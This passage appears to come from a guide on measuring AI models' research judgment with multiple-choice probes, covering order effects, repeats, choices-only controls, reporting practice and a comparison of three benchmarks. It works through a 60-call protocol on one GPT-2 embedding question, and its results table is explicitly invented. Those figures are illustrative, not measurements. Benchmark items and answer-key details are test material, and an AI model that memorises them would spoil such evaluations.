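Repeats are more useful for comparing models than for scoring one, because much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, random variation in the answers usually caused more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the gap between two models typically had to be 11 points to be significant. Either pairing the results or averaging repeats reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Research choices may behave differently, so an evaluator should measure both kinds of noise in a pilot.

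### A complete run on one question

The earlier question of whether to train or rescale a corrupted GPT-2 embedding table shows how the controls work together. Before the decision point, the agent had replaced the table with random values, which raised the loss from 10.49 to 11.50. It then noticed that the table's entries were about half as large as those in the undamaged smaller model.

The original wording needs some changes. The training option has 26 words and the rescaling option 34, and only the rescaling option names a numerical target. These versions have 17 words each:

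- **Train:** Train the embedding table on the supplied text, keep all other parameters fixed, and score the result.
- **Rescale:** Rescale the embedding table by several different factors, keep all other parameters fixed, and score the results.

Someone should check that the answer key still applies without the numerical target. The record also contains a hint, because the excerpt that Pan and colleagues print ends with the agent saying it will try rescaling.

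Every call starts a new conversation. Steps 1 to 6 include the task and the record, and every choice must end with the letter and text of the chosen option.

1. Ask, "What should the project do next to repair the embedding table? Give one concrete action in about 17 words." (10 calls)
2. List the distinct proposals from step 1 and ask, "Which of these should the project do next?" With four proposals, use the four orders of a Williams design. (4 calls)
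3. Show the supplied options with training first and ask, "Which direction should the project take next?" (10 calls)
4. Ask the same question with rescaling first, mixing these calls with those from step 3. (10 calls)
5. Remove the agent's announcement from the record and ask again, five times in each order. (10 calls)
6. Restore the announcement and also allow "neither" (with an alternative), "both" and "not enough information". Run each order twice. (4 calls)
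7. Show only the supplied options and ask, "Which option appears to be the better next step?" Ask the tested model twice in each order and four other models once in each order. (12 calls)

This takes 60 calls, 52 of them to the tested model. **All the results in this table are invented:**

| Step | Calls | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own proposals | 10 | Use the smaller model as a guide 5, rescale 3, train 1, look for reordered rows 1 |
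| 2. Choice among its own proposals | 4 | Use the smaller model as a guide 4 |
| 3. Training listed first | 10 | Train 9, rescale 1 |
| 4. Rescaling listed first | 10 | Train 6, rescale 4 |
| 5. Announcement removed | 10 | Train 8, rescale 2 |
| 6. More answers allowed | 4 | Neither 3 (use the smaller model each time), train 1 |
| 7. Options alone | 12 | Tested model: train 2, rescale 2. Others: train 5, rescale 3 |
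| Unreadable answers and refusals | 60 | 0 |

The model chose training, the right answer, in 15 of the 20 main calls, a mean accuracy of 75%. It chose training 90% of the time when that option came first and 60% when it came second, so its estimated both-order accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A difference between orders at least this large would occur about 30% of the time without any order effect. Removing the announcement made little difference.

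The open answers change the interpretation more. The model proposed training in only one of ten attempts and consistently preferred to use the smaller model, an option for which the answer key has no outcome. The evaluator can report that the model prefers training to rescaling, but not that it would have chosen to train the table without being offered that option.

Sixty calls about one question can't measure a model's general research judgment. Running each order twice for all 112 Taste-Bench research questions would take 448 calls, and collecting ten open proposals per question would take another 1,120.

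### What to report

A report on a probe should include the following:

- **The exact options and who wrote them**, so readers can look for cues such as the numerical target.
- **The orders and repeats**, because readers need both to separate order effects from random variation.
- **The model version, date and means of access**, since a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same.
- **The reasoning setting and full prompt, including the system prompt.** Fable 5's 12-point gain shows how much the reasoning setting can matter. Prompts can also restrict the answer, as in Taste-Bench, where the system message says that exactly one option is better.
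- **Unreadable answers and refusals, and how they were scored.** When Fable 5 refused a TASTE question, Baig and colleagues used its answer from the other order, then one from a lower reasoning setting, and finally Claude Opus 4.8's answer. The other order's answer can hide an order effect, and the last substitute comes from a different model. At maximum effort this affected 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt.
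- **The choices-only score**, to show how much a model can achieve without the research situation.
- **Open-ended results**, to show whether the model would have thought of the options itself.
- **The number of questions and sources, and how the interval was calculated**, so readers can judge how much the score might change with new questions.

The three benchmarks compare as follows:

| Item | Trehan and Chopra | Taste-Bench | TASTE |
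|---|---|---|---|
| Options and writer | Released; Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded authors' recommendations | Released; written by GPT-5.6 Sol | Available to safety researchers on request; written by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Orders and repeats | Both orders, no repeats in the main test | Both orders, no repeats | Both orders, with a separate check of repeats |
| Model version | Names | Names | Names, release dates and means of access |
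| Reasoning setting and prompt | Prompt and temperature, but no list of reasoning settings | Both, though some settings are only "default" | Both |
| Unreadable answers and refusals | Format compliance for the pilot only | Unreadable answers counted for each model and scored as wrong | Rule for replacing refusals |
| Choices-only score | None; measured similarity to the context | Four judge models, with accuracy published for one of four question groups | Scores without the starting question |
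| Open-ended results | None | None | None |
| Uncertainty | Wilson intervals that ignore shared papers | Bootstrap intervals that ignore shared tasks | Range expected from guessing, plus results without the four most repeated proposals |

Hiding the starting question in TASTE isn't quite a choices-only test, because the proposals themselves contain most of what the model has to judge.

Some of these gaps can be filled without new model runs. Trehan and Chopra, and Pan and colleagues, have released their models' results, so anyone can run paired tests on them and account for questions that share a paper or task. Repeats, choices-only scores for the tested models, and open-ended proposals would all need new runs.
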